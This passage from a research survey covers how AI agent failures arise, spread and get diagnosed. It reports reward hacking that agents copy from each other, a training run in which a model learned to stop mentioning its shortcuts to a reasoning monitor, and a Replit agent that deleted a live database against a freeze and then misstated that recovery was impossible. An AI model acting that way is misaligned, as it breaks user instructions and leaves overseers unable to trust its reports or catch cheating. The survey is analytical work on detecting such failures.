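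The data came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the task length at which a model succeeded half the time was four to six times the length at which it succeeded 80 per cent of the time. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the ratio would be only about 3.1. In later analyses, researchers including Ord himself fitted more flexible curves and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

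Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success rate against task length cannot show that the risk of failure falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The agent then completes 71 per cent of one-hour tasks, 55 per cent of two-hour tasks and 38 per cent of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, a success rate of 71 per cent at one hour would fall to 50 per cent at two hours and 25 per cent at four. The risk seems to fall only because the long tasks the agent completes are mostly easy ones.

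Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk rises during a task, the two short successes are more likely.

Zhao compared runs from different batches within each of METR's two public datasets. In the older dataset, the results for all five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer one, the same comparison was possible for five models and gave such evidence for three. A wider comparison of all pairs of runs, limited to tasks that people had actually completed while being timed, gave such evidence for none of ten models.

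A rising risk would fit with errors leading to more errors, but it would also appear if tasks became harder for agents faster than they became longer for people. Zhao's analysis is observational and can't separate these explanations. Doing so would require running the same task at several lengths. The analysis also rests on assumptions the data can't verify, including that repeated runs are independent.

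*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to that, with 10,664 trajectories on generated tasks of varying length. A constant loss per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type. The others had a threshold or a cliff, where strong models were nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model, so an error rate measured on one task may not apply to another. This is good evidence that added length causes failures on such tasks, but it doesn't explain how, because a few fatal errors could produce the same curve as many errors that the agent mostly repairs.

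### Two paths from a wrong answer to the next

Memory can carry an error past the end of a conversation. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, traced this with a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others. Each round has a user's question, the contents of memory and the model's answer. A wrong answer can reach the next answer by two paths:

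- memory update: wrong answer → memory → next answer
- question feedback: wrong answer → user's next question → next answer

In the refund run, the note that the customer returned order 1128 is on the first path. The second path would begin if the agent told her it had refunded that order and she wrote back to ask when the money would arrive.

To separate the paths, the researchers wrote a correct and a wrong version of one answer, which differed in a single claim. They chose independently which version went to the memory updater and which went to the simulated user who asked the next question:

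| | User receives the correct answer | User receives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory receives the correct answer | Clean run | Error enters through the question |
| Memory receives the wrong answer | Error enters through memory | Error enters through both |

All four runs share the same history up to this point. The effect of a path is the difference between its run and the clean run:

effect of the memory path = error rate with the error in memory only − error rate in the clean run

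Each conversation had 15 turns, with the error planted at turn 3. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, gave the answers, while a larger one played the user and judged whether the error was still present. When the error was on both paths, it appeared in the next ordinary answer more often than in the clean run, by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. Twelve turns after the error, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points.

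The error lasted longer in memory than in the conversation, and its effect through memory was generally stronger. After the error had disappeared from ordinary answers, a direct question about the planted fact could still bring it out, so an engineer who read only the conversation might conclude too early that it was gone. The error gradually faded when the system kept rewriting a running summary, but it stayed when the system stored each exchange separately.

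Xiao and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by restoring the conversation, the memory or both to their clean versions shortly before the third turn after the error. They measured the remaining effect by asking about the planted fact over the following turns and averaging the difference from the clean run.

| Restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | – |
| Conversation | 0.129 | 27.5% |
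| Memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

If the refund agent corrects its mistake only in the conversation, the false note can therefore lead it to repeat the mistake. Deleting only the note does not answer the customer, who is still asking about order 1128.

These results show causation because the researchers chose where the error entered and what to restore. But when they repaired the memory, they knew which claim was wrong and had a clean copy, advantages a developer would rarely have. They also tested repair on only one small model with one kind of memory.

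The comparison between the paths may also favour memory. Of 144 conversations, the researchers kept only those in which the wrong answer had put the error into memory and the correct answer had not (125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo), but they didn't require the error to reach the user's next question. The experiment therefore shows what an error does once it is in memory, as Microsoft's deliberate poisoning of an email assistant did, but not how often ordinary mistakes get there.

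The judge's reliability is a smaller concern. A second model, GLM-5.2, re-judged all 35,280 outcomes and agreed with the first judge at a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. It found fewer errors overall, but every total effect kept the same direction.

### A training penalty that taught silence

A fault can also arise in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. It may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work, such as writing code that recognizes a test and returns the expected answer. This is called reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

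Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that did not lead to a production model. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

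If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have reported a slight improvement.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. But Google was analysing existing runs, which may have differed in other ways, so the evidence is stronger than a simple association and weaker than a controlled experiment. The comparison also covers only how often the model mentioned hacking, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26 per cent rise in signs of shortcuts.

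OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found in 2025 that reading a model's reasoning can detect far more reward hacking than watching its actions and outputs alone. Google tries to preserve that advantage. It writes in its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

An admission in the reasoning is still useful evidence for diagnosis, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence. A judge that looks for a stated intention to cheat will miss a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention. AgentScope's rule for action mismatch is more likely to catch it, because the rule compares each action with the purpose stated before it. If the agent says it will write a general solution and its code returns one fixed number, the rule could flag the difference. Running the code on inputs the agent has never seen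 is a more direct check, and it works whatever the reasoning contains.

Such a check can find the shortcut but not its cause. The trajectory would look the same whether the model learned to stay silent from a misapplied penalty or from something else in its training. Only the developer's training records could show which it was.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up shortcuts from one another while they work, with no change to the model's weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The design and main analysis of each experiment were fixed in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so no correct program could pass all the tests. They were instructed not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain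 if they couldn't complete the task.

Vaid counted a submission as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models checked it without being given the experimental condition. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code from the previous round. An automatic label marked each submission as accepted or rejected, depending on whether it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of the agents in teams cheated.

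Vaid attributes this to a sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The two groups also differed in whether the agents worked in a team, but lone agents without the sentence had rarely cheated either, so the sentence is the more likely cause.

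Later in these team runs, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. On its own, this is an association, because teammates work on the same problem and may cheat for the same reason. Vaid therefore planted records with a chosen number of accepted cheats:

| Model | No cheat in the record (% cheating) | One cheat | Three cheats |
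|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

This shows causation, since the experiment controlled what the agents saw. But the effect is not universal, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

#### Permission or a working method?

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it gives them code that passes. The experiments suggest that both matter. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The cheat was unchanged, so the drop must come from the added line, but most agents still copied the cheat.

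In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 cheated anyway. Verification had not failed in MAST's terms, but the rejected code still spread because it stayed in the record, where other agents could read it.

Agents also copied cheats in 72 of 84 cases when the cheats were presented as their own earlier work, and in all 84 when the same cheats were presented as a teammate's. These agents used a reasoning model, so the fact that Qwen's thinking models resisted their own arithmetic slips doesn't mean that reasoning models in general ignore bad examples in their context.

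The behaviour also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat in the record of one problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. When the first record was also empty, 32 per cent cheated on the second problem. The gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. By contrast, the planted facts in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues lasted longer in memory than in conversation, so notes may preserve a false fact better than they preserve a habit.

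#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. When they warned the others that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12 per cent. Vaid controlled whether the honest agents posted warnings, so this difference is causal evidence that the warnings helped.

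Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. This contrast is weaker evidence, because after the start nobody controlled which agents had cheating neighbours. Cheating also had other causes. In a separate experiment, it rose from 0 to 14 per cent when agents saw six honest teammates fail the test, even though they saw no cheating. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, even with the planted cheater present. Whether a cheat spreads therefore depends on the problem, and these networks covered only two.

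#### When and where a warning helps

In teams whose record had no labels, a warning in the chat cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. Even with the warning, 82 per cent cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it had no label. Placement also mattered, as a note in the record above an honest agent's code only reduced the number of agents copying the cheat from 81 to 78 of 84.

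Another edit added an acknowledgement to the record that the test was faulty. This reduced copying from 86 to 44 per cent for gpt-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna. Agents could not pass the test honestly because the test file contained a wrong value. A diagnosis that identified only the step where an agent copied the cheat would leave in place both the faulty test and a record the next agent could copy from.

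## Two incidents traced through the layers

Researchers know where an error began when they planted it themselves, but outsiders studying a real incident usually have only the user's posts, some screenshots and whatever the company discloses. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. The published accounts establish fairly well what each agent did, but not why it did it.

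### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses. In July 2025 he was trying out "vibe coding", in which a user describes the software and an AI agent writes it. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had been using Replit's agent for nine days to build an app for a database of business contacts. Both the app and the database ran inside Replit.

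The accounts support this order of events:

1. During the first eight days, Lemkin complained of unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data, as Tom's Hardware reports.
2. He ordered a code freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes his instruction as a ban on changing any code without permission. Another instruction, quoted by SFist (2025), required the agent to show all proposed changes before making them.
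3. The agent deleted the production database, which held the live app's data. Lemkin described this on 18 July as having happened the day before.
4. When he questioned the agent, it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that the deletion could not be undone.
5. Replit recovered the data. The Stack found that the company's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes as well as code.
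6. Replit's chief executive apologized. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists a separation of databases and safer rollbacks among the company's fixes.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, so Nolan (2025) writes in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent "reportedly" deleted the data. The loss is hard to doubt, since Replit had to recover the data and its chief executive apologized.

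Judging by the outcome, the agent must have had permission to delete live data, and no lock outside the model stopped it. The database freeze was apparently only a text instruction to the model.

The word "panicked" is poor evidence of what caused the mistake, because the model's account is plausible but may not be accurate. Pan and colleagues' caution about a model's written reasoning applies even more to an explanation written afterwards, in reply to an angry user.

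Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to cover up the deletion. But he had complained of invented data before the deletion, so some of the apparent cover-up may have been the same fault continuing. The false statements alone don't establish that the agent intended to hide the deletion.

### Analysis: which layer could have stopped the deletion?

Nobody has published reruns of Lemkin's session with one part changed, so any answer is an inference rather than an established finding.

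A change at the tool layer would have been the most dependable safeguard. If the agent had been able to reach only a development copy of the database, the same command would have destroyed only test data, whether the model failed to retain the freeze instruction, misinterpreted it or ignored it. Replit's separation of databases appears to be a change of this kind. Some risk remains because someone still has to apply finished changes to the live database, and an agent with permission to do that could damage it.

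In the reasoning loop, the harness could have held every destructive command until Lemkin approved it. He had told the model to show him all changes first, which was much the same safeguard, but it relied on the model to comply. An enforced confirmation would have prevented the deletion if Lemkin had read the request and refused. People who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, so this protection is weaker than removing the access.

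A model that followed instructions more reliably would have been less likely to delete the database, but one session isn't enough to estimate by how much. Monitoring would have done the least to prevent the deletion, because an alert sent afterward would have been too late to stop it, although it could have directed Lemkin to the rollback.

The false statement about recovery was a second failure, and separating the databases wouldn't have fixed it. The Stack notes that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent, so he could have abandoned data that was still recoverable. Better training might have led the model to admit that it didn't know. A tool that listed the available restore points might also have prevented the false statement, and would have given Lemkin a way to check the agent's claim.

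The public evidence is too thin to choose one cause for the deletion itself. At least three explanations fit it:

- The freeze was no longer in the model's context, perhaps because the harness had shortened the conversation.
- The freeze was in the context, but the model treated a ban on changing code as not covering data.
- The model understood the ban and broke it while trying to solve some other problem.

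The first would be a fault in the harness and the other two faults in the model, though a clearer instruction might also have prevented the second. Telling them apart would require the exact input the model received just before it issued the command, which screenshots of the later conversation don't show. Even if the agent could quote an instruction afterwards, the instruction may not have been in its context when it issued the command, because Lemkin's questions or a stored file could have brought it back.

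### Philadelphia: a false tip during a test

The Philadelphia incident is better documented because Anthropic had the trajectory and described part of it. The company was running an automated test in which Haiku 4.5 invented sample tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out on the live internet. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's description of the instructions. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

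On 18 July 2026, the model opened a page about an unsolved killing on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects tips. It filled in and submitted the tip form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page described no suspect (PhillyVoice, *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*). The model left the optional name and contact fields blank, which is consistent with the rule against entering personal data. Anthropic says the test records indicate that the model wrote the tip as sample content, not to mislead the police.

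The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that police procedure also requires a person to review every tip. The error left Anthropic's system, and someone else's safeguard stopped it. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so it is unclear whether a similar one would be stopped again.

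Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases it covers had minimal real-world impact. The company said publicly that most of them involved Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping, but no restriction blocked Haiku 4.5 from using the tip form.

The model probably did not break an explicit rule by submitting the police form. According to Anthropic's own description of this test, the rules allowed submissions. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* reports that the model had instructions to fill in forms without submitting them, and that it sometimes submitted them by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. This would change the diagnosis if it applied to the police form, but UA.News probably merged two cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip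 on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) separates this incident from a case in which the model submitted forms that it should not have.

### Eighty-one days from tip to notification

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | Haiku 4.5 submits the tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police |
| 8 October | The company and the police meet |
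| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report, and the police make a statement |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The dates show that detection took 72 days and notification another nine, so faster reporting could have saved at most nine days.

Anthropic described a weakness in its monitoring before it found the tip. On 31 August, after more serious incidents, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. It is not publicly known whether the sample included this test.

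Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often a common problem occurs, but a poor way to find a single event. If a company reviews a share q of its transcripts at random, and n of them contain a similar incident, then

chance of reviewing at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the company reviewed 5 per cent of transcripts, an invented figure, it would have a 5 per cent chance of reviewing a transcript that is the only one of its kind, and a 64 per cent chance of reviewing at least one of twenty. The reviewing program would also have to detect the problem. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of its pre-release models for escapes from test environments and for badly configured environments. That search would not have found a released model submitting a form on a site that the test allowed it to visit.

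According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic ended the test that had produced the tip and added a validation mechanism for future tests. It also halted other tests, redesigned them or moved them offline, and said it was changing its training. It suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safety and monitoring measures were reliable.

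UA.News reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked all the unwanted actions when the company retested those cases. This is a useful regression test (a check that a known fault does not return), but it gives less assurance about forms and websites where the developers haven't yet seen problems.

In response to the reporting delay, US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. This rule can shorten the second interval in the table, but it only helps once a company has noticed the incident.

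### Analysis: which layer could have stopped the tip?

The effects in this table are inferences too.

| Layer | Possible change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training against inventing witness statements for real authorities | Prevents the tip if the model recognizes that the form is real |
| Loop | A separate check of each invented task before the agent carries it out | Prevents the tip if the check considers who will receive the text |
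| Tool | Offline copies of pages, or a browser that cannot submit forms | Prevents the tip whatever the model decides |
| Monitoring | Prompt review of every transcript | Shortens the delay but does not prevent the tip |
| | A check that can block an action before it happens | Prevents the tip if the check classes it as harmful |

As with the deleted database, the protection that depends least on the model's judgement is at the tool layer, but it is harder to design here. Deleting a production database is a distinct kind of command that a coding agent rarely needs. Web agents routinely submit forms, and the same action can start a harmless search or send a statement to the police. Blocking every submission would make many realistic tests impossible, so the tool layer needs software that can determine what a particular form does before allowing it.

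Anthropic's August changes included a classifier that stops an agent's action before it runs. As the company described it then, the classifier looked for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Internet access was part of the design of the Philadelphia test. A monitor that checks actions before they run can still miss harms it wasn't built to recognize.

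Changing the instructions would have taken less work. A ban on submitting forms would probably have prevented this tip, but the agent might then have used something else the list didn't forbid, such as a chat window or a button that books an appointment. Anthropic's August guidance for outside evaluators recommends naming the permitted actions and targets as well as the forbidden ones. That is difficult when pages are selected at random, because the tester doesn't know in advance which websites the agent will visit or what their buttons do.

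A law professor writing in PhillyVoice argues that the model treated any action not on the forbidden list as acceptable. This explains the tip well, but two other explanations also fit. The model may have treated the page as practice material with no real recipient. Or it may have correctly treated the form as live but classed an anonymous tip as not "destructive", a word the published part of the instructions doesn't define.

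Anthropic could test these explanations on a simulated copy of the page. It could run the model many times on each of three versions of the instructions: the original, one with an added sentence saying that police officers read the tips, and one with a clear definition of "destructive". If the sentence about police officers greatly reduced submissions, the model had probably failed to consider that the form was real. If only the definition reduced them, the wording of the rules would be the better explanation. In August, the company said it was using reruns with targeted changes like these to investigate its earlier security incidents.

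Even those reruns might not identify a single cause. The tip required a model that would invent a witness statement, instructions that permitted submission and a browser connected to the real police site. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the tip. Li and colleagues' source label would probably be "mixed", but Anthropic couldn't use that label to decide which of the three to change first.

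## Where the taxonomies agree and where they differ

Missing evidence limited the diagnosis of both incidents. Even with a complete record, investigators could have described either failure in several ways, because each taxonomy sorts failures by different criteria.

### One refund under five taxonomies

In the invented refund run, the agent paid €90 for order 1128 although the customer had sent back order 1182. The table below applies five taxonomies' definitions to this run. The last column covers a variant in which the database has swapped the two orders' statuses, the agent follows the record correctly, and an investigator later discovers the swap.

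| Taxonomy | Label for the original run | Step | Label if the database had swapped the statuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven-layer stack | Layer 5 (models) or layer 11 (AI agent) | None | Layer 6 (data) |
| MAST | No or incomplete verification; perhaps also disobeying the task specification | None | Perhaps no or incomplete verification |
| Stage and capability grid | Agentic; execution; reasoning or perception | 3 | Non-agentic; execution |
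| AgentDebug | Reflection or planning error | 3 | System error |
| AgentRx | Misinterpretation of tool output | 3 | Inconclusive, with a label the judge makes up |

AgentRx, AgentDebug and the grid of Li and colleagues all trace the failure to step 3, where the agent mishandled the lookup result, but some classify that mistake in more detail than others. Barke and colleagues give AgentRx's judge three questions about a misinterpreted tool output: whether the agent had received relevant output, whether it drew a conclusion from it, and whether that conclusion contradicted the output or omitted a crucial part. The refund agent overlooked the order's status, so all three answers are yes. An annotator using AgentRx doesn't need to know whether the model misread the status or read it correctly and ignored it, a distinction that the grid and AgentDebug both require.

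The grid and AgentDebug also define "planning" differently. In the grid, it is the stage before the agent starts the work, so a choice at step 3 belongs to execution. In AgentDebug, it is the module that decides what to do next at any step. Pooling counts of "planning errors" from the two taxonomies would therefore combine different kinds of errors.

MAST labels a whole run, and its best-fitting mode here is the missing check before the payment. In AgentRx, that missing check would be a separate failure only if a policy or plan had required it. An engineer who starts from MAST's label would probably make the harness compare the order's status with the request, while one who starts from AgentRx's label would look at how the lookup tool presents its results to the model. A change in either place could have prevented this refund.

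The stack doesn't settle whether the original run belongs in layer 5 or layer 11, but it classifies the swapped statuses well. AgentRx can classify the original run but not the swapped statuses. Its "system failure" category covers only tools that the agent can't reach, so a tool that responds promptly with a wrong answer fits none of the nine categories.

### Four rules for choosing the decisive step

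Suppose a refund agent succeeds at a task in 60 per cent of attempts, and one failed attempt goes as follows. All the percentages are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Chance if it had got this step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misspells the customer's name in its notes | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | Opens an archive without return statuses instead of the live database | 20% | 75% |
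| 3 | Picks the most recent order instead of asking the customer | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | Pays for that order, which it cannot undo | 0% | 95% |

Four common rules select four different steps:

- **First mistake:** step 1, although it did no harm.
- **Greatest downstream effect:** step 2, if the effect is the loss in the chance of success. That loss is 40 percentage points.
- **Error whose correction rescues the run:** step 3, if a rescue means success in at least nine of ten reruns. Step 4 also passes, but the usual tie-break is to take the earliest.
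- **First unrecoverable failure:** step 4, because the agent still had a small chance before it paid.

Steps 2 and 3 differ because the loss at a step depends on what the agent usually does there. This agent usually opens the right database, so its choice at step 2 was unusually bad. At step 3 it nearly always picks the most recent order, so its chances were already poor and fell only slightly when it did so again. Asking the customer at that point would still have saved the run almost every time. A developer who wants to change the agent's habits should therefore look at step 3, while a program that decides when to abandon an attempt should react at step 2.

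Small changes in wording can also change which step is chosen. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest incorrect action that contributes to the failure, which rules out the misspelt name and makes step 2 decisive. *DeFA* (2026) applies the rescue test but, when several steps pass, compares how directly each explains the failure, so it could select the payment. Barke and colleagues' annotators would probably choose step 2, because the agent did not recover from it, even though it still could have.

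Labelling every step that contributed to a failure, as *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* does, still requires judgment. If an agent sends the same unsuccessful query several times, the annotators accept the first attempt as reasonable exploration and label all the repeats.

Researchers have applied different definitions to the same labels. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* describes the Who&When labels with its own definition, although the dataset's creators used the rescue test. Ma and colleagues, who built DoVer, point out that an agent may make several attempts in one run, each with its own decisive error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares its own "origin" steps with the Who&When labels for 88 runs. It treats an origin earlier than the labelled step as consistent with the label, and only a later one as a disagreement. A benchmark that requires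 an exact match would score both as errors.

### Measuring where a run was lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured two of these quantities on real runs. They took 47 failed attempts by an agent to repair software bugs, rebuilt the state of the work at many points, and let the agent continue from each point repeatedly. If V(t) is the share of continuations from just after step t that succeed, then

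loss at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

They called the step with the largest loss the decisive step. The point of no return was the earliest step from which they could be confident that the chance of success stayed below 15 per cent. It came a median of six steps after the decisive step.

In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before step 6 and in none of 32 started after it. At step 6 the agent ran a harmless file search, but it had just adopted the wrong theory about which part of the code contained the bug. Three LLM judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong theory in full. A fourth marked step 49, a test run that passed.

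Most failures had no such clear break. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the total loss. The method also needs a lot of computation, with an average of 331 continuations per run, and it is imprecise. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating it, it found the same decisive step only 28 per cent of the time. A benchmark that accepts only one exact step therefore requires more precision than even this method can provide for many runs.

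The choice of step matters if a program uses it to restart the agent. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the best measured point would raise expected success from 44 to 57 per cent, while restarting at a judge's "first mistake" would lower it to between 36 and 41 per cent. They assumed that restarting at the measured points never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, which favours those points in the comparison. When they actually restarted the agent from the measured points, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 per cent if it had continued.

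### Why coverage depends on the sample

Li and colleagues found that 63 per cent of their GitHub records belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 of MAST's own trajectories and found that only 7.6 per cent received a label that is not in MAST. Both results can be correct, although they seem to contradict each other.

The main difference is the sample of failures, which affects how much a taxonomy covers. For example, a taxonomy that covers everything except service outages would miss 60 of 100 bug reports if 60 concerned outages, but only 8 of 100 benchmark runs if outages caused 8 to fail. GitHub records contain many failures of outside tools and services, for which MAST has no mode. MAST's modes come from trajectories like those AgentRx labelled.

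The studies also count different things. Li and colleagues count every failure they can separate in a bug report, including a malformed tool call that the agent later corrected. AgentRx labels only the failure that decided the run's outcome, so it leaves out corrected calls. The categories also differ in breadth. A broad AgentRx category such as "instruction or plan adherence failure" can easily overlap with a MAST mode, but many of Li and colleagues' 65 types are too specific to match one.

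Both figures are rough. Li and colleagues got the 63 per cent by matching types instead of reading each record. When they read 50 of the records, they judged that 39 did not fit MAST, compared with 33 by type matching. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, which gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.32. The finding that MAST misses more than half of these records is fairly safe, but the exact share is uncertain.

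The 7.6 per cent figure depends on an automatic labeller. On the mixed set that includes MAST runs, AgentRx's best configuration chose the annotated category 59 per cent of the time. The labeller could therefore have missed some unfamiliar failures or reported some that weren't there.

Li and colleagues matched each of the 14 MAST modes to at least one of their own types, but they acknowledge that MAST distinguishes coordination failures more finely. A team that replaced MAST with their larger taxonomy would gain labels for outages and bad input formats, but could lose the distinction between an agent that withholds information and one that ignores it.

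### What the kappas measure

| Labelling task | Preparation | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MAST: which of 14 modes occur in a run | Three rounds of joint revision | 0.88 |
| MAST: the same task on new systems and benchmarks | Definitions already settled | 0.79 |
| AgentRx: category of the decisive failure, 30 runs | Shared guidelines | 0.87–0.93 |
| Grid: pilot | Early codebook | about 0.3–0.4 |
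| Grid: source, stage, capability and type, 230 records | Revised codebook; second person trained on separate records | 0.61–0.79 |

These values can't be used to rank the taxonomies. A MAST annotator makes 14 yes-or-no decisions per run, an AgentRx annotator picks one of nine categories, and the grid requires four labels per record. The 30 AgentRx runs also came from the same three settings the annotators had used to develop the categories. Barke and colleagues don't separately report agreement on the decisive step, which may be much harder to agree on than its category.

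Calibration, in which labellers practise together and settle borderline cases, probably explains much of the rise in the grid's kappa after the pilot. It makes counts more consistent, which is necessary for comparing them over time. But calibrated labellers may agree because they have learned the same convention, even where another diagnosis would be equally reasonable.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, by contrast, three experienced annotators reviewed 289 runs with no guidance on what a correct strategy would look like, and could mark as many steps as they wished. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2 per cent were marked by all three annotators and 56.1 per cent by only one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of good work. For instance, one annotator might expect the agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

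Those percentages understate agreement because they leave out the steps that all three annotators considered fine. They also include minor errors that no annotator might have chosen as decisive. Still, they suggest that a kappa near 0.9 depends on a shared convention as well as on the runs.

For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators divided the failed runs among themselves and then discussed them until everyone agreed on each label. This may well improve the labels, but since each run initially had only one annotator, the final agreement doesn't show how often three people would have chosen the same label independently.

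Planting errors in a benchmark avoids disagreement over where they are, but the labels can still make a poor test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark with planted errors in which one agent system almost always stopped writing out its reasoning after the faulty step. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, ignoring the content of the steps, was right 99.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8 per cent. Judges trained on these labels scored at least as well as the rule, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. A developer who chose a judge by its original score could therefore get one that had learned only to detect where the reasoning stopped.

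### When LLM judges disagree

LLM judges often disagree about which step caused a run to fail. For *ReCast* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each named the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. The valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs, or 51 per cent. Two of the three judges agreed on another 346, and the remaining 384 went to human reviewers.

Shen and colleagues found much less agreement than *ReCast* did. They had three OpenAI models, each from a different generation, judge 47 failed and 10 successful runs. All three gave the same answer for only 3 of the 57 runs, and the closest pair, GPT-5.5 and o3, agreed on 21. Longer runs may explain part of the gap, since more steps give judges more ways to disagree. The failed runs had 40 to 100 steps, whereas *ReCast* excluded only runs with a single step or none. Shen and colleagues' judges could also answer that there was no mistake,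 and o3 did so for 13 of the 47 failures.

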